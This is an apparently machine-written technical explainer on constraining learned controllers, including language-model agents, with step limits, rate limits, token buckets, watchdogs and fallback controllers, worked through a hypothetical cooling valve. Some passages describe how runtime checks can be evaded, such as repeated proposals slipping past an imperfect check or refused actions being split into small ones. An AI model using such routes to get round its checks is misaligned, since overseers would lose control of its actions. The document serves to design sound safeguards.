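# Watchdogs, Step Limits and Action-Rate Limits for Learned Controllers

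## How learned controllers oscillate, stall or take a bad action

A *learned controller*, also called an *agent*, is a trained model that repeatedly chooses actions that affect a system and observes the system's response. The system may be a boat, an aircraft, a network connection, a cooling plant, or a software project in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Engineers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results.

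Agents often outperform the hand-written controllers they replace, but nobody can predict from inspecting a neural network how it will act in every situation. Engineers therefore add simpler, separate mechanisms. Some limit the size and frequency of the agent's actions. Others, called *watchdogs*, monitor the agent and intervene when a stated condition holds.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. A sensor measures the system, and the model uses the measurement to produce one action or a short sequence of actions. Each run of the model is one *inference*. An *actuator*, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the action. The next measurement shows the system's response, along with anything else that has happened in the meantime. The time between two successive actions is the *control interval*.

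*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains negative feedback using a thermostat, which raises the heating when the room is colder than its setting. In negative feedback, the controller acts to reduce the deviation it measures, so it corrects even errors that nobody foresaw. If a motor delivers less torque than commanded, for example, the shortfall shows up in the next measurement. But every correction relies on a measurement that is already slightly old. If the delay is long enough, or the controller reacts too strongly, a correction that was right when the sensor took its reading arrives after the system has reversed direction and pushes it further from its target.

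Language-model agents run in the same kind of loop, but in text. The model reads its context (the task, the earlier steps and the latest results) and issues a command. The surrounding software, called the harness, executes the command and adds the output to the context. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a feedback loop in the engineering sense. It defines "control lag" as the number of steps between when an anomaly, such as a failed command, is detected and when the model receives a corrective signal. During those steps, the model keeps acting on corrupted information about the task.

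### A cooling valve

The following example is constructed for illustration and describes no real plant. An agent sets a cooling valve anywhere from 0% (closed) to 100% (fully open), once every 10 seconds. At 50% the cooling balances the incoming heat and the temperature holds still. Each percentage point away from 50% changes the temperature by 0.002 °C per second, downwards when the valve is further open and upwards when it is further closed. The *allowed departure*, meaning how far the controlled quantity may move from its target before harm begins, is 2 °C in either direction. With v for the valve position in percent,

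rate of temperature change = −0.002 × (v − 50) °C per second.

Suppose the temperature is on target and a single inference opens the valve fully. The valve is now 50 points from balance, so the temperature falls by 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 °C per second. The agent can't respond to a new measurement until it next acts, 10 seconds later, and by then the temperature has fallen by 1 °C, half the allowed departure. A second bad output of the same size would use up the rest.

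Returning the valve to 50% stops the temperature from falling but does not recover the lost degree, because the system is then in balance and the temperature stays where it is. To raise the temperature again, the agent must keep the valve below 50% for some time. The example is also easier to control than a real plant because its valve moves instantly, its thermometer has no delay and its heat load never changes.

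### Four ways to fail

A learned controller can take an extreme action in a single inference if its design allows a wide range of actions. Orca, a learned controller for network congestion, adjusts the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit before an acknowledgement comes back. According to *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), Orca takes the window computed by TCP Cubic, a conventional algorithm, and multiplies it by 2^(2a), where a is the model's output and lies between −1 and 1. A single inference can therefore cut the window to a quarter of Cubic's value or raise it to four times that value.

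*Oscillation* is repeated reversal of the actions, or of the controlled quantity, without settling. A controller can oscillate and still perform its task well. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) describes an agent that does well at the video game Pong while shaking its bat up and down for no purpose, and a simulated car that keeps shifting between changing lanes and changing speed. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) lists overheating and mechanical failure among the consequences of oscillation in real drones. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues cut a drone's power consumption by almost 80% by training for smoother actions.

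A *stall* is a state in which the agent sends nothing, sends outdated actions, or acts without making progress. A crashed process is a simple example. Orca stalled in a less obvious way in one of the tests by Yang and colleagues. About 17 seconds in, queueing delays were low and Cubic proposed a window above 100, which would have filled the idle link. The model was still sending actions on time, but it kept cutting the window to below 50, and the sending rate stayed low for a long stretch. A language-model agent that keeps rerunning the same failing command has stalled in the same way.

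A steady-state error is a small error that remains after a system has settled. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports one from flights of an unmanned aircraft, whose learned controller settled away from the orientation it was supposed to hold. The simulator had shown no consistent error of that kind. In a simple model from control theory, such errors can arise when a controller computes its output only from the present error. For example, a robot driving uphill needs a constant extra force to keep its speed. As *Physical AI* explains, this kind of controller supplies the extra force only while some error remains, so the robot climbs a little too slowly for as long as the slope lasts, even though no single action looks wrong.

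### Why trained models are prone to these failures

Hand-written controllers fail in these ways too. Trained models have some extra reasons to.

Training cannot cover every situation a controller will meet. Yang and colleagues attribute Orca's periods of poor performance to this limit. They argue that a poor reward would have corrected the model if it had met those inputs in training, but no set of training runs contains every combination of network conditions. *Tune to Learn* (2026) attributes the difference between simulated and real movement in robot reaching tasks mainly to states outside the model's training experience, not to instability in the low-level controller. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to protect operating systems that use trained models, points out that training data can also become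 stale after a routine kernel update.

Networks can also react strongly to meaningless differences in their input. When Yang and colleagues added random noise of at most 5% to Orca's delay reading, the model kept using a small window even when the reading indicated a nearly empty queue, leaving much of the link idle. It used a larger window when given a similar reading without the noise. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) attribute oscillating actions to the same oversensitivity. The feedback loop makes the problem worse, because an exaggerated action moves the system and the controller then overreacts to the real deviation in the next measurement.

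Timing can also cause problems. Simulators usually provide exact measurements at exact moments. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that measurements on a real walking robot are noisy, late and unevenly spaced, and some never arrive, which makes controllers trained on perfect information brittle. Inference adds a delay that varies, because a language model needs longer for a longer answer and a busy processor slows any model. *Physical AI* argues that the worst-case time matters here, not the average, because an accurate estimate of an old state can be less useful than a rough estimate of the present one.

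### Why a good average does not rule them out

Training maximises a total or average reward, and evaluations often report one too. Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, trained several controllers for a small autonomous boat and tested them on a river. One controller, trained in a simulator fitted to a single zigzag manoeuvre, had training rewards comparable to the others' but missed a turn and became unstable on the water. Each controller had only three runs, but this one's path error averaged 2.909 m, about seven times the best controller's 0.417 m.

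A fault can also be present all along without affecting the reward much. Controllers trained with two of Kwak and Hwang's methods earned nearly the same reward for lifting a simulated cube, 136.1 and 134.0, but the one with the higher reward oscillated two and a half times as much by their measure.

A daily average can hide a rare bad action, as the cooling valve shows. The agent acts every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day. If 99.99% of its inferences are right and the rest open the valve fully, that happens about once a day. If the agent then closes the valve completely for one interval, the temperature is back on target after 20 seconds, and the episode adds about 0.0001 °C to the day's average departure. Two bad inferences in a row, however, would reach the 2 °C limit. An unfamiliar input will often last longer than 10 seconds, so bad inferences are likely to come in runs.

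Saxena and colleagues note that hand-coded operating systems also break reasonable performance bounds, but that engineers hold learned ones to a stricter standard. They think learned systems will have to meet that standard before engineers adopt them.

### The protective chain

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a learned controller's capability from its authority to act. Even if the agent is the most capable part of the system, its commands should reach the machinery only under certain conditions. The chain that imposes those conditions runs from the agent through action limits, detectors, a switch and a fallback to the actuator.

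The agent provides the control performance, but its assessment of its own actions is unreliable, because whatever causes a bad action may also distort the assessment.

Limits adjust each command before passing it on. A *step limit* is the largest change allowed between one action and the next. Dividing it by the control interval gives the maximum *slew rate*, or change in the command per second. For example, a limit of 10 percentage points every 10 seconds allows 1 point per second. A *cadence limit* sets a minimum control interval, a maximum or both. Limits work from the first bad output and don't require a diagnosis. But they slow urgent corrections as well as mistakes, and they don't stop a long series of small steps in the wrong direction.

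Detectors check for faulty behavior that the limits don't prevent. They compare commands, measurements and clock readings with stated conditions: too many reversals, no progress, an error that has lasted too long, or no fresh command before a watchdog timer runs out. Most need data collected over time to tell a fault from an ordinary correction, and the system keeps moving while they collect it.

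When a detector's condition holds, the switch disconnects the agent and connects the fallback. The detectors and switch together make up the watchdog. A *trip* occurs when the watchdog takes control away from the agent, and a *false trip* is one that occurs while the agent is working acceptably. False trips reduce performance, and enough of them will tempt an operator to turn the watchdog off. The switch can also alternate repeatedly between controllers, so designers set a *hold time*, the minimum time a controller stays in charge after taking over.

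The *fallback* is the action or simpler controller that takes over after a trip, an arrangement best known from the Simplex architecture. For the valve, it might be a fixed 50% opening or a plain thermostat rule. The fallback has to keep the system safe but need not match the agent's performance, and it can keep the system safe only from some states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. The states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe form the *recoverable set*, and a trip has to happen while the system is inside it. The choice of fallback matters even within this set, because a valve fixed at 50% would leave the temperature as far from its target as it was at the trip.

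The actuator carries out any command the switch passes on, whether sound or bad, although mechanical stops may limit its travel. Its movement also may not match the command. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) found that uncompensated friction in robots leaves a systematic offset that a learned controller cannot anticipate.

### Why the protection runs separately from the model

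If the watchdog ran inside the agent's process, one crash would stop both. Separation also lets the protection work without any account of what went wrong. Hobbs and colleagues open with an example in which the controller was human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It used the state of the aircraft and needed no model of the pilot. The same independence lets engineers retrain or replace an agent without repeating the safety argument, though Hobbs and colleagues add that they still need some confidence in the main controller.

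In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a runtime check's guarantee holds regardless of which agent proposes the actions. The agent must have no route to the actuator that bypasses the check. Retries can also weaken the guarantee. If a check wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that submits up to ten harmful proposals will get one through with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With up to fifty proposals, the probability is about 92%. This can happen without a hostile agent, since some planners routinely propose again after a rejection. The paper's remedy is to certify the whole set of permitted actions at once instead of testing proposals one by one.

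Running the watchdog as separate software does not help if it reads the same faulty thermometer as the agent. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that if two states produce identical measurements but call for different safe actions, no check can be both reliable and useful. Adding checks can also create problems. Saxena and colleagues warn that with several checks, correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system swings between the two. Such interactions are hard to find by studying the design, which is one reason engineers use *fault injection*, in which they deliberately cause a fault to see whether the protection responds.

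## Limiting how far each action can go

Engineers can limit an action's value, its change, or both. A *value limit* sets the range in which the action must lie. With a(t) for the action at step t,

lowest value ≤ a(t) ≤ highest value.

In the same notation, a step limit of δ means

|a(t) − a(t − 1)| ≤ δ.

Value limits and step limits prevent different mistakes, so most systems need both. A value limit that keeps the cooling valve between 30% and 70% stops the agent from opening it fully, but the agent can still move the valve across that whole range in a single inference. A step limit of 5 percentage points prevents that jump, but without a value limit, ten wrong steps in a row can still take the valve from 50% to fully open. A limiter can apply both by first moving the requested action to within δ of the previous one and then into the permitted range.

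The "previous action" has to be the last command the actuator received. Suppose the valve is at 50%, the agent requests 100%, and the limiter sends 55%. If the limiter then compares the next request with the agent's last *request*, a second request for 100% counts as no change, and the limiter sends the full 100%. The same mistake can happen after an operator or the fallback has moved the valve.

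### How many wrong steps the valve can survive

If the temperature is on target with the valve at 50%, a 5-point step limit means one wrong action can move the valve at most 5 points from balance. The temperature then drifts by up to 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 °C per second, or 0.1 °C by the next action 10 seconds later. Without the limit, one wrong action could move the valve 50 points, and the temperature could drift by 1 °C in the same time.

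A repeated mistake costs more each time, because every step adds to the last. The valve is 5 points off during the first interval, 10 during the second and 15 during the third, so the temperature drifts by 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3 °C. After k wrong steps in the same direction, the total is

0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + k) = 0.1 × k(k + 1)/2 °C.

Five wrong steps shift the temperature by 1.5 °C and six shift it by 2.1 °C, so the sixth exceeds the allowed departure of 2 °C. An agent that keeps commanding a fully open valve now takes about 58 seconds to reach that limit, up from 20.

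This count assumes that the valve jumps back to 50% as soon as the wrong steps end. If the return obeys the same limit, the valve has to pass back through every intermediate position, and the temperature keeps drifting the same way while it does. The return adds 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2 °C, which brings the total to

0.1 × k² °C.

Four wrong steps now cost 1.6 °C and five cost 2.5 °C, so the system survives only four.

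Both counts also depend on the starting point. Suppose the fault begins just as the temperature comes down to its target, with the valve still 10 points open from a legitimate correction. The first wrong step then leaves the valve 15 points off instead of 5. From there the system survives four wrong steps if the valve can jump back, and two if it can't. A designer should therefore calculate from the worst state that normal operation produces.

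### Choosing the limit and the detection time together

The calculation also runs backwards, from the time a detector needs to the largest step limit that is safe. Each point away from balance costs 0.02 °C per interval. If the agent can take k wrong steps before the watchdog trips, a step limit of s points keeps the temperature within 2 °C when

- s ≤ 200 / (k(k + 1)), if the fallback may jump straight to 50%;
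- s ≤ 100 / k², if the fallback has to obey the same step limit.

| Time before the trip | Wrong steps | Largest safe step, fallback exempt | Largest safe step, fallback limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 3 | 16.6 points | 11.1 points |
| 40 s | 4 | 10 points | 6.2 points |
| 60 s | 6 | 4.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 s | 10 | 1.8 points | 1 point |

Doubling the detection time cuts the safe step to between a quarter and a third of its former size, so it makes sense to choose the step limit and tune the detector together. A detector that waits longer to avoid false trips forces the agent to move more slowly even when nothing is wrong.

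Whether to exempt the fallback depends on what the limit protects. Some limits protect the machinery, such as a limit on valve speed that prevents pressure surges, and the fallback must obey those. Other limits exist only because nobody fully trusts the agent, and applying them to the fallback slows its response without making anything safer. Where both reasons apply, the simplest arrangement is a tight limit on the agent's output, ahead of the switch, and a looser one at the actuator that applies to every command.

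The step limit must also be large enough for the agent to respond to changes in heat load. Suppose the load jumps just after an action, so that balance now requires the valve at 80%. With no step limit, the agent could correct this at its next action, and the temperature would rise by 0.6 °C. With a 5-point limit, it needs six steps, during which the valve is 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points short, and the temperature rises by 2.1 °C. The limit is meant to prevent such rises, but here it adds 1.5 °C even though the agent has made no mistake.

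A 6-point limit would be better here. It holds the rise to 1.8 °C and still tolerates five wrong steps with an exempt fallback (1.8 °C) or four with a limited one (1.92 °C). The smallest step limit isn't always the safest, because a tight limit delays every correction, and that delay can make a loop oscillate.

### Limits that make dangerous states unreachable

The valve calculation covers one quantity and one kind of mistake, a run of steps in the same direction. Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) cover every possible sequence of commands at once in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*. They assume an attacker has taken over the commands, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what chose them, so it applies equally to a faulty model.

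They describe the system by a linear rule,

x(k + 1) = F x(k) + G u(k).

Here x lists how far each quantity is from its target, and u lists the commands. The matrix F describes how the deviations change when the commands are zero, and G describes the effect of the commands. Each command's value must satisfy uᵢ² ≤ γᵢ. The aim is to find the states the system can reach from its target if somebody picks the worst permitted commands forever.

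Computing that set exactly is too hard, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the target. The ellipsoid contains every x for which

xᵀPx ≤ m,

where m is the number of commands and the matrix P sets the shape and size. If x is a single number, so is P, and the ellipsoid is just an interval around the target.

To see why the system can't leave the ellipsoid, write V for xᵀPx, which acts as a squared distance from the target. The method looks for a P, and a number a between 0 and 1, such that whatever the state and the commands,

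V(next) ≤ a × V(now) + (1 − a) × (u₁²/γ₁ + … + uₘ²/γₘ).

The commands obey their limits, so each fraction in the last bracket is at most 1 and the bracket is at most m. The new V is then at most a weighted average of the old V and m, so if the old V was at most m, the new one is too. V starts at zero, so it never exceeds m. A standard optimisation program finds the P that gives the smallest ellipsoid for a given value of a, and the search repeats this for a range of values.

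The second half of the method uses this analysis to choose command limits. The engineer describes each dangerous region as cᵀx ≥ b, such as a tank pressure above its rating. The ellipsoid does not cross into that region if cᵀP⁻¹c ≤ b²/m. The program then searches for the loosest command limits that meet this condition, to limit the effect on normal operation. In an example with two commands, the hardware allowed sizes of up to 2.83 and 3.16. Excluding one dangerous region reduced these to 2.75 and 2.27. Excluding a second reduced them to 1.33 and 0.87, less than half the hardware limits.

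The case study simulates a platoon of three vehicles driving at 60 km/h, 1 m apart. Each vehicle has a basic controller that keeps its distance and a secondary controller that adds acceleration commands based on data from a wireless network. When the secondary commands could reach about 1 m/s², an attacker who took them over after 25 seconds made two vehicles collide. The method reduced the limits to roughly 0.2 m/s², and the same attack then caused no collisions. The tighter limits also made the platoon take longer to settle at its intended speed.

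The guarantee covers only the secondary commands. F already includes the basic distance controller, and the proof assumes that this controller keeps working. This resembles a common arrangement for learned controllers, where the model adds a correction to a conventional controller's output. The result supports limiting such a correction tightly, but it is much less useful when the model alone controls the brakes.

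Tight limits can also keep the system from reaching states it needs, as in the valve example when the heat load jumped. *Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018) extends the approach to this problem by designing limits for which the reachable set includes the states operators need and excludes the dangerous ones.

The bound fails for systems that are unstable without control. When all the commands are zero, the inequality for V requires V to shrink at every step, which can't happen in a system that moves away from its target by itself. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set of such a system is unbounded, however small the permitted commands are.

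For such systems, a tighter limit can make things worse. If a balancing robot's lean grows by 10% per step without correction, and the largest command removes one degree per step, then at 10 degrees the strongest correction only just cancels the growth. Beyond that angle, the robot can't recover. Halving the limit lowers this threshold to 5 degrees. If the limit also applies to the fallback, it shrinks the recoverable set, which is a strong reason to exempt the fallback in systems of this kind.

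The cooling valve system is marginally stable. Its temperature neither recovers nor runs away by itself, so the effect of any constant valve offset adds up. Holding the valve one point from balance breaks no reasonable limit, but the temperature still reaches 2 °C in less than 17 minutes, so slow errors need a separate detector.

Suppose instead that the room loses a tenth of its temperature deviation through its walls in each interval. With a value limit of 40% to 60%, the valve stays within 10 points of balance and can change the temperature by at most 0.2 °C per interval. The walls offset that much at a deviation of 2 °C, so the deviation would stay within 2 °C indefinitely, even without a detector. A step limit alone could not ensure this, because enough small steps can move the valve to any position.

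### Clipping, scaling and projection

When the agent's action exceeds the limit, the limiter has to substitute a different one. For a single valve, the obvious substitute is the nearest permitted position, but there are more options when the agent controls several actuators.

*Clipping* reduces each component that exceeds its limit to that limit and leaves the others unchanged. *Proportional scaling* multiplies the whole change by one factor, small enough that every component fits within its limit. Suppose a robot arm may move 5 mm per step along each of two axes, and the agent requests 10 mm along the first and 2 mm along the second. Clipping gives 5 mm and 2 mm, so the arm moves at 22 degrees to the first axis instead of the requested 11. Scaling gives 5 mm and 1 mm, which keeps the direction but moves the arm less far along the second axis than the limit allows.

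Scaling therefore suits components that describe one movement, but works badly for unrelated components because a fault in one affects all of them. If the first component jumps to 1,000 mm, scaling also shrinks the second to 0.01 mm, and the arm almost stops moving along the second axis, even though nothing was wrong there.

*Projection* selects the permitted action closest to the requested one. It gives the same result as clipping when each component has its own limit, but can give a different one when a limit applies to several components together, such as a cap on the total power of several motors. Finding the closest action then usually requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step, which adds delay to the control loop.

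Clipping can alter a large share of a robot's actions. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making trained robot policies run faster or slower without retraining them. The simulator used in the experiments clips each component of an action separately, at 0.05 m for translation and 0.5 radians for rotation, which can change both the size and the direction of a movement. When the researchers requested double speed, 59.7% of the actions exceeded the original bounds, so they widened the bounds fourfold, and no action reached the new ones. They used the wider bounds for every method they compared at a changed speed, so their success rates don't show how much the original clipping would have hurt performance.

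On the real robot, the limits were 35 mm of translation and 60 milliradians (about 3.4 degrees) of rotation per step. At 30 steps per second, the translation limit allows a speed of roughly 1 m/s. No command in the tests exceeded these limits. A step limit should be wide enough that normal operation rarely reaches it, so that reaching it is a sign of trouble.

The same experiments show that making a trained model's steps smaller can lower its success rate. One comparison method slowed the robot by splitting every action into smaller ones in the same direction. Across four real tasks, with 20 attempts each, the unmodified policy succeeded 93.8% of the time, while the comparison method succeeded 82.5% of the time at a requested half speed and 55.0% at a requested fifth. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to the change of pace, which gives the model sequences of observations that were not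 in its training demonstrations. Their own method keeps steps closer to their original size when the predicted motion changes direction, as it tends to during grasping and placing, and it succeeded 90.0% of the time at a requested fifth of the speed. A limiter added after training can cause a similar mismatch whenever it is active, because the model then receives observations that result from actions it did not output.

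### Building the limit into training

One remedy is to let the model learn with the limit in place. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, do this with a formula at the model's output, which they call DD-SRad. The network produces an unrestricted number u for each joint, and the formula turns it into an action:

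new action = previous action + R × u / √(1 + u²).

The fraction always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the action can never change by more than R. R is the smaller of the step limit and the distance to the highest permitted value if u is positive, or to the lowest if u is negative. The formula therefore enforces both the value limit and the step limit. For a valve at 97% with a 5-point step limit, R is 3 points upwards and 5 points downwards, so u = 1 moves the valve to 99.1% and u = −1 moves it to 93.5%. The network also receives the previous action, because the permitted actions depend on it.

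Clipping would allow the same range of actions, but once a request is beyond the limit, making it slightly larger or smaller doesn't change the action. Training then gets no information about which way to adjust the request. Under DD-SRad, every change in u changes the action at least a little. The effect is very weak when u is large, so training also penalises large values of u. With tight limits, a penalty weight of 1.0 made a simulated walking robot use only about a fifth of the movement it was allowed, and a weight of 0.0001 gave the worst results of all.

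Liao and colleagues tested the formula on four simulated robots with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. They compared it with two forms of clipping. In the first, the limiter clips the controller's output, but the learning algorithm still attributes the results to the unclipped actions. In the second, the algorithm accounts for the clipping. The table gives the average return (total reward) over five training runs, under tight limits that differed between joints.

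| Simulated robot | Algorithm | Clipping the learner ignores | Clipping the learner knows about | DD-SRad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SAC | 1,517 | 1,998 | 3,112 |
| Ant | TD3 | 1,998 | 2,917 | 4,260 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 5,191 | 5,204 | 5,620 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 4,420 | 5,291 | 5,498 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 1,798 | 3,796 | 4,290 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 1,484 | 3,641 | 4,329 |
| Hopper | SAC | 1,278 | 2,319 | 2,610 |
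| Hopper | TD3 | 849 | 3,256 | 3,312 |

In all eight cases, DD-SRad earned a higher return than the clipping that the learner ignores, and in six of them its return was about twice as high or more. But in five of the eight, most of the improvement already appears in the middle column, so telling the learner about the limit seems to matter more often than the exact formula. For the HalfCheetah trained with SAC, a variant that replaced the fraction with another smooth function, tanh, came within 2% of DD-SRad, a gap much smaller than the variation between training runs.

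The tight limits themselves also reduced return. With SAC and DD-SRad, the HalfCheetah reached 5,925 under loose limits and 28% less under tight ones. The Hopper's return fell by only 6%. How much a step limit reduces return depends on how much fast movement the task needs.

They also simulated two Unitree humanoid robots, the H1 and the G1. They calculated each joint's step limit from the manufacturer's specifications, multiplying its top speed by the control interval of 0.02 seconds and a safety factor. For the H1, this gave limits of 0.40 for the hips, 0.25 for the knees and 0.18 for the ankles, in normalised units. On rough ground, the H1 fell in 48.7% of trials with DD-SRad and 88.0% with clipping that the learner doesn't account for. It fell in every trial with an earlier formula that held every joint to the strictest joint's limit. On flat ground, the G1 fell in 0.3% of trials with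 DD-SRad and 0.0% with clipping.

A limit derived from a joint's top speed is based on what the motor can do, so it may still let the robot move far enough to hurt somebody. The designer should also work out how far the robot can move safely, using a calculation like the one for the valve, and apply the smaller limit.

A softer approach is to penalise large changes during training instead of ruling them out. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, apply it to a simulated aircraft whose controller keeps learning as it flies. They set a threshold of 0.01 degrees for the change in the control-surface command between steps. The penalty's weight rises while the predicted change is above the threshold and falls while it is below, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a fixed weight. Without the penalty, the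 controller reacted so aggressively that its commands hit their limits. With it, the commands settled within 6 degrees of neutral after about 15 seconds of learning.

Li and van Kampen state, however, that their rule can't guarantee that the commands will always stay within the threshold. The commands briefly exceeded it whenever the tracking error passed through zero, although in the better versions the control surface, which lags behind the commands, stayed within the limit. In one version, the smoothness penalty kept growing and made the actions rougher, because the controller became sluggish, fell behind its target near the peaks of the manoeuvre, and then changed its commands rapidly to catch up.

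DD-SRad's guarantee is stronger, since its formula can't produce an action outside the limits it is given. But the formula runs inside the agent's own software, where a wrong configuration file or an outdated "previous action" can let actions exceed the real limits. It is safer to train the model with the limit and also keep a plain clipping limiter outside the agent. The outer limiter shouldn't change any actions in normal operation, so if it does, something in the agent has gone wrong.

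### Actions without a step size

The size of a valve movement is the distance between two positions, but restarting a server or deleting a database table has no such distance. A designer can instead measure these actions by what they affect: the number of machines, customers or records, the amount of money, or the share of network traffic.

Both kinds of limit also apply to an agent that installs new configurations on a service's machines. Suppose the service runs on 200 machines and needs at least 160 of them. A value limit caps how many machines may run a new configuration at once. A step limit caps how many the agent may change in one action, say 10. If every change disables the machine it is made on, the service keeps running after four actions and fails at the fifth. Total downtime follows the same formula as the valve. Over k intervals with one action in each, the first ten machines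 are down for k intervals, the next ten for k − 1, and so on, for a total of 10 × k(k + 1)/2 machine-intervals.

The limiter has to count a command's effects, whatever its length. A language-model agent can delete one file or ten thousand with a single line of text, depending on where it puts a wildcard character. The harness should list the items a command would affect before running it, and refuse to run it if it can't produce that list.

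Refusing an action that exceeds its limit is often better than clipping it. Clipping works when a smaller action does part of the same job, such as moving a valve less far or restarting only the first 10 of 50 machines. But running half of a database migration can leave the data in a worse state than running all of it or none. If large actions are refused, the agent may split them into many small ones that each pass, so a limit on the number of items each action can affect needs to be paired with a limit on the total over time.

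Some choices have no natural order or quantity. A heat pump, for example, may heat, cool or stand idle. For such choices, a list of permitted transitions serves the same purpose as a step limit. The list might require the pump to stand idle between heating and cooling.

Irreversible actions need stricter limits, because the valve calculation assumed that somebody could eventually move the valve back. Nobody can unsend a payment or restore a file that has no backup, and a fallback that takes over afterwards only prevents further losses. An agent limited to deleting ten records per action can still delete all of them by repeating the action. The limit should therefore apply to the running total, and only a person who has checked the results should be able to reset that total.

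Often the designer can make the action reversible for a while. The harness can move files to a holding area for a day before erasing them, or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. The delay should be longer than the watchdog needs to detect a fault, so that the watchdog trips while the action can still be undone. If no such delay is possible and a single mistake would be unacceptable, the step limit should be zero, so the agent may propose the action but someone else has to approve it.

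## Limiting how often the agent acts

A step limit bounds the size of each change but not the number of changes. With a 5-point limit, an agent that acts every 10 seconds can take six wrong steps in a minute and shift the temperature by 2.1 °C. If somebody moves the model to a faster processor, so that it acts every 5 seconds, and keeps the same step limit, it can take twelve wrong steps in a minute. The valve is fully open after ten, and the temperature shifts by 3.75 °C in that minute. It passes the 2 °C limit after 42 seconds instead of 58. If the agent acts once a second, the temperature passes the limit after about 25 seconds, not much later than the 20 seconds with no step limit.

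### Minimum and maximum intervals

A minimum interval between actions blocks any that come too soon after the last one. It reduces wear from rapid back-and-forth movement, which a step limit allows as long as each movement is small.

A maximum interval deals with the opposite problem, an action that stays in force after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the room is 0.5 °C too warm and the agent correctly opens the valve to 60%. The temperature falls by 0.02 °C per second and reaches the target after 25 seconds. If no further action arrives, the temperature keeps falling, and 100 seconds later the room is 2 °C too cold.

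The longest safe interval between actions is the allowed departure divided by the fastest drift that a permitted action can cause. If value limits keep the valve between 30% and 70%, it can be at most 20 percentage points from its balance position. The temperature then drifts by at most 0.04 °C per second and takes at least 50 seconds to go from its target to the limit. A designer would set the maximum interval well below 50 seconds, because the temperature is rarely exactly on target when the agent stops acting. If the agent exceeds the maximum, a timeout switches control to the fallback.

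### Limits per second and per window

The valve's step limit failed because it was tied to the action and not to the clock. A slew-rate limit of r points per second fixes this by allowing each action a change of at most r times the seconds since the last one. If the agent acts every Δ seconds and always steps the wrong way, the temperature shift after T seconds is

0.001 × r × T × (T + Δ) °C,

as long as the valve has not reached its end stop. At 0.5 points per second, a minute of wrong steps costs 2.1 °C with a 10-second interval and 1.95 °C with a 5-second one. Acting faster no longer makes the fault worse. The limiter has to use its own clock for this, since an agent with a timing fault may report the wrong interval.

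A plain limit of 0.5 points per second allows a 30-point jump after a minute without moving the valve, because the unused allowance builds up over those 60 seconds. A limit per window, such as 30 points in any 60 seconds, also lets the agent move the full 30 points at once, and a valve 30 points off for a minute shifts the temperature by 3.6 °C. The problem is worse if the limiter resets its count at the start of each clock minute, because the agent can then move 30 points just before the reset and 30 more just after it.

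A *token bucket* limits both the burst and the long-run rate. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens per second, and moving the valve by one point costs one token. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process.) For each request, the limiter does the following:

1. Add r tokens for every second since the last request, up to a total of B.
2. Work out the change from the last command the actuator received to the requested position.
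3. If the change is larger than the number of tokens, cut it to that number.
4. Send the command and remove one token for each point moved, in either direction.

In any period of T seconds, the valve can move at most B + rT points in total. If the valve starts at balance, the temperature shifts by at most 0.002 × (BT + rT²/2) °C, however often the agent acts. With B = 10 and r = 0.2, the largest shift in a minute is 1.92 °C, just inside the allowed departure. In the following trace, which uses those values, the agent makes one sound request, then two bad ones, and later tries to return the valve to 50%.

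| Time | Tokens after refill | Requested position | Position sent | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 56% | 56% | 4 |
| 5 s | 5 | 100% | 61% | 0 |
| 10 s | 1 | 100% | 62% | 0 |
| 40 s | 6 | 50% | 56% | 0 |
| 70 s | 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last two rows show that the limit also slows recovery. The bad requests used up the tokens, so the agent needed two attempts, 30 seconds apart, to undo them. Exempting return movements from the limit would speed up recovery, but it would also let an oscillating agent swing the valve back every time without using a token. It is safer to require a token for every movement the agent makes and exempt the fallback.

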